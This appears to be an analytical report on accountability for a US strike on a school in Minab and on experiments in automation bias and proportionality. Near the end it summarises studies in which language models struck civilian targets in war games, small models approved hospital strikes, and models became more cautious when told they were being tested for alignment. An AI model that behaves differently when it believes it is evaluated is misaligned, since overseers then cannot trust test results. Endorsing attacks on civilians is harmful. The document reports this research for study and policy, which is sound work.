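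A state that breaks the law of war must make full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation. The UN mission urged full compensation for the victims and guarantees against repetition, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The Pentagon more often makes ex gratia payments, which admit no wrongdoing. In an earlier case involving Iran, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Iran based its case partly on a 1955 treaty that the United States has since ended, so a similar claim over Minab would be harder to bring.

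Orenstein finds a duty to investigate in customary law, the Pentagon's own manual and a standing order of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and argues that a credible allegation is enough to trigger it. The duty does not depend on a court. The Pentagon opened an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, a procedure in which a commander appoints an officer to find facts and recommend action. Kumar quotes an unnamed official who told NPR that the inquiry would establish "how this mistake happened".

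That description assumes the strike was a mistake before the investigators have reported. They may explain the error well without asking whether anyone knowingly took the risk. Kumar doubts that they will address war crimes, since US inquiries into earlier strikes rarely did. Investigators could reasonably establish the facts first and consider prosecution later, but evidence of what people knew is easiest to collect at the start.

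Orenstein concludes that the law requires a thorough, independent and public investigation. The case for thoroughness is clear, but the customary rule he cites covers investigation and prosecution and does not expressly require publication. Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, accuses the administration of stonewalling. Even if secrecy is lawful, it prevents outsiders from judging whether the United States has met its duty.

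### Commanders

A commander who approves an unlawful attack is directly responsible for that decision. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes that the superior fails to prevent or punish.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if he or she "should have known" of a crime by subordinates. Orenstein thinks command responsibility is unlikely to apply, because he reads the article as requiring that a commander knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The article sets that test for civilian superiors. The lower test for military commanders may make little difference at Minab, because command responsibility requires a crime by someone else. If the officers who prepared the target made an honest mistake, they committed no war crime for the commander to prevent.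 A prosecutor would first have to prove that one of them was reckless or acted with intent.

Establishing direct responsibility requires evidence, still missing, of whether the person who approved the target saw any warnings about old data and what they asked the staff. A commander who knew that the records were unreliable and ordered the strikes anyway could be reckless even if every subordinate acted in good faith.

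Kumar extends the argument to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who cut the civilian-protection staff and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. She describes a possible pattern of "systematic recklessness". The cuts could help show that senior leaders accepted a greater risk to civilians, but cutting an office is not itself a war crime. A prosecutor would need evidence that Hegseth had been told of a specific danger and ignored it, and that staff in the abolished posts might have caught this error. On present evidence, his responsibility is political rather than criminal.

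### Dereliction of duty and the database

Orenstein considers the most realistic criminal charge to be dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The charge does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school.

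Other military charges fit badly because the code contains no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder and manslaughter. Kumar quotes Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, as comparing the problem to "forcing a square peg through a round hole".

The officers at Central Command who created the coordinates are the most obvious people to investigate. Under US doctrine, targeting officers are expected to consult all sources of intelligence, not rely only on a database label. A court-martial would need to establish which officer had that task, how much time there was and whether a superior had told the staff to skip the checks. An officer whose request for a new image was refused would have a good defence, though the person who refused it might not have one.

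The case against the people who maintained the database is less straightforward. Someone at the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command was responsible for the school's entry, but the published US rules set no schedule for updating entries. Several people probably held the job during the ten years the label was wrong. Military courts generally cannot try dereliction after five years, so they probably can no longer try whoever missed the conversion in 2016. Orenstein says Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, which would exclude the agency's civilian analysts. An analyst whose superiors had shifted the focus to China or North Korea may not have neglected any duty.

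The analyst who recognised the school years ago may have done everything the job required. Investigators would have to establish who received the finding, whether it included a request to change the label, and who failed to act on it. If someone opened the message and ignored it within the last five years, that could support a charge, but a message sent to an unused mailbox would mostly be evidence of a badly designed procedure.

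### The software companies

No public evidence establishes that Maven caused the error, and Palantir, its main supplier, denies that it did. A claimant would have to prove that the software contributed to the strike, that the company was at fault, and that a court could hear the claim.

Bo's account of such platforms places much of the responsibility on their military users. Planners choose which datasets the system uses, and the software can flag old data and prompt further checks. In Bo's view, failing to set up these functions properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The armed forces would be responsible for that breach. A company would be more exposed to liability if it had delivered a system whose age warnings did not work, or had known that users could not see them. The contract, settings and logs would help establish which of these happened.

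Even a claimant with good evidence might lose in an American court. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the United States and the makers of Aegis, the computerised air defence system on the *Vincennes*. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that the law does not allow such suits over combat operations. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, only individuals such as executives and engineers. A prosecutor would have to prove that they knowingly contributed to a crime, and supplying software that later displays a wrong label falls far short of that.

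### A gap in responsibility or in proof

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose behaviour nobody could predict or control. Blaming the maker or the user seems unfair in such a case, which leaves nobody to blame. Bo raises a related concern that investigators may be unable to reconstruct what went wrong if the reasoning of targeting software is opaque.

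The known facts of Minab do not fit this description. People failed to correct a label, used it to produce coordinates and approved the target, and each of them could have checked what the building was. If a model ranked the school highly for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the timing of the strike would not be fully explained, but the people who had to verify the target would still be responsible.

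Many people may therefore share responsibility in ways that are hard to prove. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law cannot give the public the immediate clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. This limit is understandable when guilt depends on what somebody knew. But months after the strike, the larger obstacle at Minab is that the Pentagon holds most of the evidence and has not released it.

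Even after publication, there might be nobody to convict. If six people each had a fairly good reason to trust the person before them, each may be only slightly at fault, and criminal law does not combine six small faults into one crime. The law of state responsibility can combine them, because the conduct of all six counts as the conduct of the United States. Compensation and an official admission would therefore be appropriate even if no officer deserved prison.

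The criminal law also has a gap. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so an officer who reads a warning and goes ahead is more exposed to prosecution than one who never opens the file. On its own, that rule gives people a reason not to look. The offence of dereliction of duty partly corrects this because it also covers people who should have known of the risk, but it applies only if they had a clear duty to check.

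## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong advice

The people who approve a strike are legally expected to notice when a recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this by asking them to judge a target, giving them advice from a machine and recording whether they change their minds. They look for both automation bias, in which people rely too much on the machine, and algorithm aversion, in which people reject its advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

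### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds to answer and saw only part of each aircraft.

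After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification, and the participant could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25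 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because about half the advice was correct. Participants had identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The results therefore indicate who listens to AI, but they don't measure who fails to catch its errors.

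### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues used the same task to count how often people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 took part for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had been to university. The researchers counted these switches, their measure of automation bias, only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

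Cadets did so in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). These totals include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. For the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated error rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 per cent and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

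West Point's training may explain this result, though Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were warier of AI, with more disagreeing than agreeing that it is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. The cadets also took the adviser's testing into account, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had been extensive. But they were also more likely to have studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were much better at the task too, getting 77 per cent of practice aircraft right against the public's 52 per cent. Statistical adjustment can reduce the effect of such differences but cannot rule it out.

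Measured algorithm aversion was almost equal, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The measure seems too crude to support that. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. Keeping that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

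### Random advice about drone strikes

People were far easier to mislead in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children.

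The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know its advice was random. Its advice differed from their judgement half the time, and they never learned which had been right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
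| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell by 18 and 24 percentage points when the robot disagreed. Across all trials, including those where the robot agreed, accuracy fell about half as much.

When the robot agreed with participants, they almost always kept their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and gave them no new evidence. A reviewer in a targeting cell could likewise become more confident in a wrong judgement because the software's recommendation matches it.

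The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed text. Their initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answers had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed them. Participants were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

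The cadets' results may have differed from the drone participants' because of what each group could check. Cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, while the drone participants could only remember an image they had seen for less than a second. An analyst who can order a new photograph is more like the cadets, but one who sees only a label and a score has even less to go on than the drone participants, who at least saw the image.

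### Trainee and serving officers

An Australian experiment supports this explanation. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

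The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one set of clips, participants made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so there were errors that correct labels could have prevented. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes, or ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that some might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues on the same experiments, limits the finding to simple scenes in which people feel sure of what they see.

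In the largest military study, the Israeli *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

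This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve anything a machine proposes. But the study measures how willing people are to approve a strike, not whether they can tell a right target from a wrong one. A reviewer might reject a third of the software's proposals and still approve every mistaken one. The study also doesn't refute the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, since people answering a survey have no quota of targets to meet. Anger may matter too, as participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the full paper in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

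In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in imaginary AI systems with different features. The officers had more trust in systems that served non-lethal purposes, were precise, left people some control and were under international oversight. Lushenko reads this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The survey shows that senior officers have sensible criteria for trusting AI, but an officer with those criteria can still miss a mistake in a target folder.

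People may also be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice than of its identifications. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a computer program could understand right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. A reviewer might therefore challenge software's advice on how many civilian deaths are acceptable, yet accept without question its identification of a building as a barracks.

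### Twenty wrong strikes in a thousand recommendations

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors stop 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, and the other 20 become wrong strikes. If the reviewers also approve all 950 correct recommendations, about 2 per cent of the strikes are wrong. At the same rates, 5,000 recommendations would lead to 100 wrong strikes.

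The 60 per cent figure is invented, but the experiments give a rough idea of what is realistic. The published figures can be used to estimate how often people in each group ended up with the right answer despite wrong AI advice. The estimates for the two aircraft groups assume that first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, which is probably generous because the practice rounds had no time limit.

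| Group | First answer right | Still right after wrong AI advice | Errors missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 77% | about 69% | 16 |
| Young members of the public | 52% | about 34% | 33 |
| Drone participants, first experiment | 72% | about 34% | 33 |

The last two groups missed errors equally often, but for different reasons. In the aircraft task, most of the public's misses came from people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had no reason to object when the AI gave the same answer. The drone participants usually began with the right answer, but about half of those who did changed it when the robot disagreed. Training against automation bias would mainly help people like the drone participants. The planners in Minab were probably more like the public, because their records already described the school as a military building, and they would have needed better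 information to disagree with the software.

Adding a person to a machine does not guarantee a better result. Lushenko cites research in which teams of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations. If they rejected 10 per cent of these, they would drop 95 valid targets to stop 30 wrong ones. An army can accept that more easily with fixed buildings than with mobile missile launchers.

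### Why better software can have errors that are harder to catch

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. They probably learn from experience to stop checking. A reviewer who sees 50 recommendations a day will come across two or three errors a day if 5 per cent are wrong, but only one about every 20 working days if 0.1 per cent are wrong. All the careful checks in between then seem like a waste of time.

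The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. As engineers remove the obvious ones, such as a lorry that the software labels as a tank, the rest will increasingly be cases where all the available data point to the same wrong answer, as with a school that still has an old military code.

Less careful review can cancel out an improvement in the software. If 5 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 20 wrong strikes go ahead. If the error rate falls to 3 per cent but reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the errors, 21 go ahead. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, at most ten go ahead even if reviewers catch nothing. Better software is therefore still worth having, provided that commanders do not use its reputation to justify many more strikes or less checking.

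### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. When the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, overrode that identification with their own wrong judgement.

Failures of the Patriot air-defence system in 2003 show the opposite danger. According to Horowitz and Kahn, errors in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews followed an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings, so the organisation had already made them likely to rely on it before anyone had to make a decision.

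Whether distrust of the software protects civilians depends on what it recommends. A reviewer who distrusts a proposed target and rejects it will usually spare someone, but a reviewer who dismisses a warning that the target may be a school or an airliner can cause civilian deaths. For automatic checks for schools to work, reviewers would therefore need to be sceptical of the target list but take the warnings seriously. General training to be wary of AI could make them ignore the warnings as well as the target list.

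### From a survey to a targeting cell

The participants in these experiments differed from the staff of a targeting cell in ways that could make the results overstate or understate how well staff catch wrong advice. They were volunteers who worked for minutes rather than a 12-hour shift, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey. No superior was waiting for a longer target list, and no colleague had already approved the answer. If a commander orders staff to accept the software's output, a reviewer may pass on an error without any bias. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute such errors to the organisation rather than to the individual.

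Real reviewers also have advantages over experiment participants. They may know the region, have hours to review a planned target and be able to call another agency. They also know that a mistake could kill people, which is not the case in a simulation. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants judged one image at a time and could not ask for another.

Another large difference is that the advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments, compared with 5 per cent in the example of 1,000 recommendations. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but this meant the participants had not had weeks of good advice to make them complacent.

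Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission in the aircraft experiments, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. This gap matters for schools and hospitals because a reviewer may take the lack of a warning to mean that somebody has checked the area around the target.

The evidence on time pressure and workload is thin. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was AI and 4.1 points when it was human. Participants had less time in some rounds and saw less of the aircraft in others, and the harder rounds always came last. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of time from those of poor images and tiredness.

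### Remedies

The aircraft and drone participants judged each target before they saw the advice, as is commonly proposed. More than half of the drone participants' answers still changed when the robot disagreed, so a first judgement is not enough when people are unsure of it. Making them think harder about it may help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which measures that forced people to reason for themselves reduced their reliance on AI. That experiment was about planning healthy meals, so the method still needs to be tested on targets.

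The evidence that training helps is somewhat more direct. The West Point cadets made fewer than half as many automation-bias errors as the public, but they weren't randomly assigned to attend, so the difference may not be due to their training. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts and then give all of them the same wrong recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI might even backfire, because people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most often.

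Giving reviewers more time is a reasonable precaution, but the experiments do not show how much it helps. In Kabul, eight hours of watching the same car did not correct the mistake. Extra time is most useful when reviewers can use it to consult another source.

A general warning that the software can make mistakes does not reliably help reviewers catch wrong advice. The drone participants heard such a warning and still deferred to the software in most disagreements, while a similar warning may have led the Australian trainees to ignore the labels. Information about a particular system's testing looks more promising, since the cadets adjusted their behaviour to it.

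Explanations can also mislead. In the Israeli study, more detail made people as willing to approve the software's targets as those from human analysts, which is an improvement only if the targets are right. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a suspected barracks, a recent photograph and the date of the last check would probably be more useful than an explanation of how the software calculated its score.

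Armed forces could measure their reviewers' performance by secretly adding recommendations known to be wrong and blocking any resulting strike order. That would replace the invented 60 per cent with a figure measured on tired staff working with real folders under a real commander. The planted errors would have to be rare, because reviewers who expect a test every hour will check more carefully than usual.

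## Experiments on how people and language models weigh civilian harm

An armed force can test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations, such as a school labelled as a barracks, but only when the right answer is known. This doesn't work for proportionality, because the law prohibits "excessive" harm without giving a number. If experienced people gave similar answers to the same case, their answers could still serve as a standard for judging software. Several experiments have looked for such agreement.

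### Experts who agree on the rule but not on the number

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. Participants were given two wartime scenarios and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they were 289 academics in law or moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

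The researchers tested whether experts gave similar answers, whether the answers changed with facts that ought to matter, and whether people resisted bias. Unlike the public, academics and officers responded well to the relevant facts. They also understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on particular cases.

People can understand a rule and still disagree about how to apply it. In an invented example, one officer would accept up to 2 civilian deaths to destroy a minor depot and up to 10 to destroy a major one, while another would accept up to 20 and 100. Both accept five times as many deaths for the more valuable target, so both are weighing harm against advantage. But if a strike on the major depot would probably kill 15 civilians, the first officer would refuse it and the second would approve it, so the safety of people living nearby would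 depend on which officer was on duty.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the missing element is a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths. He told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team had hoped experts would help find it, but "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, yet Israel adopted loose limits on civilian deaths in October 2023. The officers answered as individuals, years before the war, so their answers are compatible with those limits. But the contrast suggests that survey answers are a poor guide to what an army will permit in a war.

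Some lawyers object to such surveys because a paragraph of text leaves out most of what a commander would know. Janina Dill replied to this criticism of her own survey in Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*. She accepted that context matters, but argued that after considering all of it, a commander still has to decide how much loss of life a military gain is worth. She sees this as a moral decision that military expertise does not settle.

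Both points are reasonable. Experts who read a short scenario may imagine different facts, so some of their disagreement might disappear if they had a full target folder. The invented officers above would still disagree, because they know the same facts and value them differently.

### What changes people's answers

*Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler) reports six studies in Israel and the United States on how political views affect the number of civilian deaths people will accept. In most of them, participants read about a country fighting in self-defence that plans to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area. They then gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. According to a summary of the results, *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova,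 2026), participants on the right gave much higher numbers than those on the left. This was true whether the enemy was Iran, North Korea or an invented country, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as neutral observers. The difference came mainly from how much weight people gave to protecting individuals from harm.

In the last study, participants saw data suggesting that their own political side either tolerated or opposed civilian casualties. This changed what they believed about their side but not how many casualties they would accept themselves. The result is modest evidence against the fear that an official casualty threshold will change what officers themselves consider acceptable, although an order from a superior may have more influence than an opinion poll.

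In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) ran five experiments in which 2,204 people judged whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if doing so would also kill a bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was.

Giving an unidentified bystander less weight than an identified civilian is a mistake under the law, because the presumption of civilian status means both should count equally. The result also matters for software design, because an officer may give less weight to the life of someone a screen labels "unknown" than to the life of someone it labels "civilian".

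In some tests, the American public responds to the value of a target. In an experiment described by OpenGlobalRights, a website on human rights, participants read about a meeting of Taliban leaders in an Afghan village. A small strike would probably kill 20 civilians and had a 45 per cent chance of destroying the target, while a large one would probably kill 200 and had a 90 per cent chance. The large strike would therefore kill four more civilians for each percentage point it added to the chance of success. *Not Just a War Theory*, an analysis of American public opinion on the ethics of combat, concludes that Americans are less willing to kill foreign civilians when destroying the target would bring a smaller advantage, but that their judgements strongly favour protecting American soldiers. De Wijze and colleagues found that the public responded less to such facts than experts did. The findings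 may differ because choosing between two strikes is easier than naming an acceptable number of deaths.

*What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes an American experiment in which the kind of weapon affected people's approval of a strike even when the expected casualties and the chance of success stayed the same.

All these answers may be more humane than the participants' real views. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues warn in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* that people asked to name an acceptable number of deaths may give the answer that makes them look good. This would affect the size of the numbers more than the differences between groups, unless some groups feel more pressure to seem merciful.

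Software therefore has no single human standard to match, although people agree that more harm needs more justification and that a more valuable target can justify more harm. Almost everyone would reject a program that ignored either principle, but one that accepted ten deaths instead of 30 could match one group of experts' judgements and contradict another's.

### Three language models in 90 simulated crises

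In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined what large language models choose to attack when they play countries in a conflict. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. In every simulation, six copies of the same model played six invented countries for 14 turns.

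On each turn a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were actions other than military strikes, such as sending a message. The other 15 were strikes, five each on military, purely civilian and dual-use targets. Drinkall counted any strike on a purely civilian target as a breach of the rule of distinction.

Drinkall scored the harm by giving each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, the average from three real attacks on similar places in the past ten years. A bridge scored 5, a power station 10 and a railway station 30. Among the civilian targets, a refugee camp scored 86, a hospital 210 and a residential city 221. Drinkall warns that these numbers are useful for comparing models but do not predict how many people would die.

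| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty score, turns 5–9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Average casualty score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

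The casualty scores are averages per strike on a civilian or dual-use target. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, but the other differences in that count could be due to chance. The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns take 252 actions in all. If they chose at random, a sixth of these, or 42, would be strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA-3.1 made fewer than four such strikes. The models were clearly avoiding civilian targets most of the time, but bombing a refugee camp is illegal even if it happens rarely.

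The simulations provide more evidence about distinction than about proportionality. Every target of a given type has the same score, so the scores rose over time because the models chose more harmful types of target, not because they accepted more deaths for the same military gain. Strikes on military targets have no casualty score, so an attack on an airbase beside a school would count as harmless, even though a commander would have to weigh civilian deaths in such a case.

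The study used general-purpose models, two of them released in 2024, to play national leaders in a game. None of them was targeting software that an army has used. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression and that the study has no human players for comparison. People in the same game might also have become more violent as the crisis went on. The results still show that the choice of model can change how often a system proposes an unlawful attack, which is a reason to test models before using them for planning.

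### Tests of newer models

Newer models do better when the question is explicitly about a military plan. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included human shields, dual-use infrastructure and military sites beside protected buildings. The researchers measured how often a model's recommendation complied with the applicable legal limits.

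Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent, and often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have special protection. Compressing the weakest model to save memory reduced its score from 31 to 7.5 per cent. An army that wants software to work at the front without a network connection might have to use a small model like these.

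Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. Models that mentioned the relevant legal limit more often also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think most violations happened because a model failed to identify the limit. The leading models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims conflicted.

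The grading has two weaknesses. The three models that marked the answers were also among the nine under test, although they had to follow a checklist written by experts in military law. The more basic weakness is the checklist itself, in which three experts used past cases to turn proportionality into a list of items for comparing expected advantage with expected harm. De Wijze and colleagues' results suggest that three other experts might have set a different limit on acceptable harm. In the hardest cases, a high score may therefore show only that a model agrees with this checklist.

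Language models recall the rules better than they apply them. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military rules and doctrine. The best models, most of them from 2024, answered more than 93 per cent of questions correctly in most categories, but scores were lower on moral reasoning. Similarly, the experts in the 2020 study understood the principle well but agreed much less about particular cases.

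A single sentence in the prompt can also change a model's priorities. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The descriptions of the war varied in five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with a statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

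That sentence lowered the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 once it was added. This shift came from a drop in the effect of success. The effect of civilian deaths did not, on the whole, increase significantly.

Chupilkin studied decisions to start a war rather than to strike a building, but the result suggests that a model may be more cautious in tests like *WARBENCH* than in a military headquarters if it recognises the scenario as a safety test. A planner who reads only the model's recommendation cannot tell which set of priorities produced it.

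### Whether software can compute proportionality

Some lawyers think that engineers could program proportionality into a system, for example as a cautious limit on civilian harm. Taylor Woodcock, one of the two researchers who concluded that Lavender violates the law, argues that software which recommends whether an attack is proportionate is unfit for the purpose. On this argument, proportionality is a standard rather than a rule like a speed limit, which a camera can apply. Somebody must interpret "excessive" and "military advantage" in the circumstances of each attack and justify the result with reasons that other lawyers and officers would recognise. Machine-learning software finds statistical patterns in past data, so although its output may look like a legal judgement, no one has reached it by that kind of reasoning.

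Suppose a program rates a depot's military value at 5 and multiplies it by Sulitzeanu-Kenan's coefficient to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. A coefficient of 2 permits 10 deaths, and a coefficient of 6 permits 30. The data on the depot don't show which coefficient is right. Engineers could estimate one from past strikes, but the estimate would reflect what commanders had accepted, including any deaths they should have refused to accept. They could also average experts' answers, but if one expert said 2 and another said 100, the average would not necessarily be right.

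A number can also measure something different from its label. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a person and an AI system jointly assessing a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. Their model produces a proportionality score, which is slightly positive for the first 30 minutes of an hour's planning. Then the person's trust in the AI collapses and the AI loses authority. Because the formula ties military advantage partly to the AI's authority, the calculated advantage falls below zero, even though the air defences are worth as much as before. Maathuis and Cools designed the model to study teamwork, and this link may be useful for that purpose, but an officer who saw only the final score could mistake a loss of trust for a change in the target's value.

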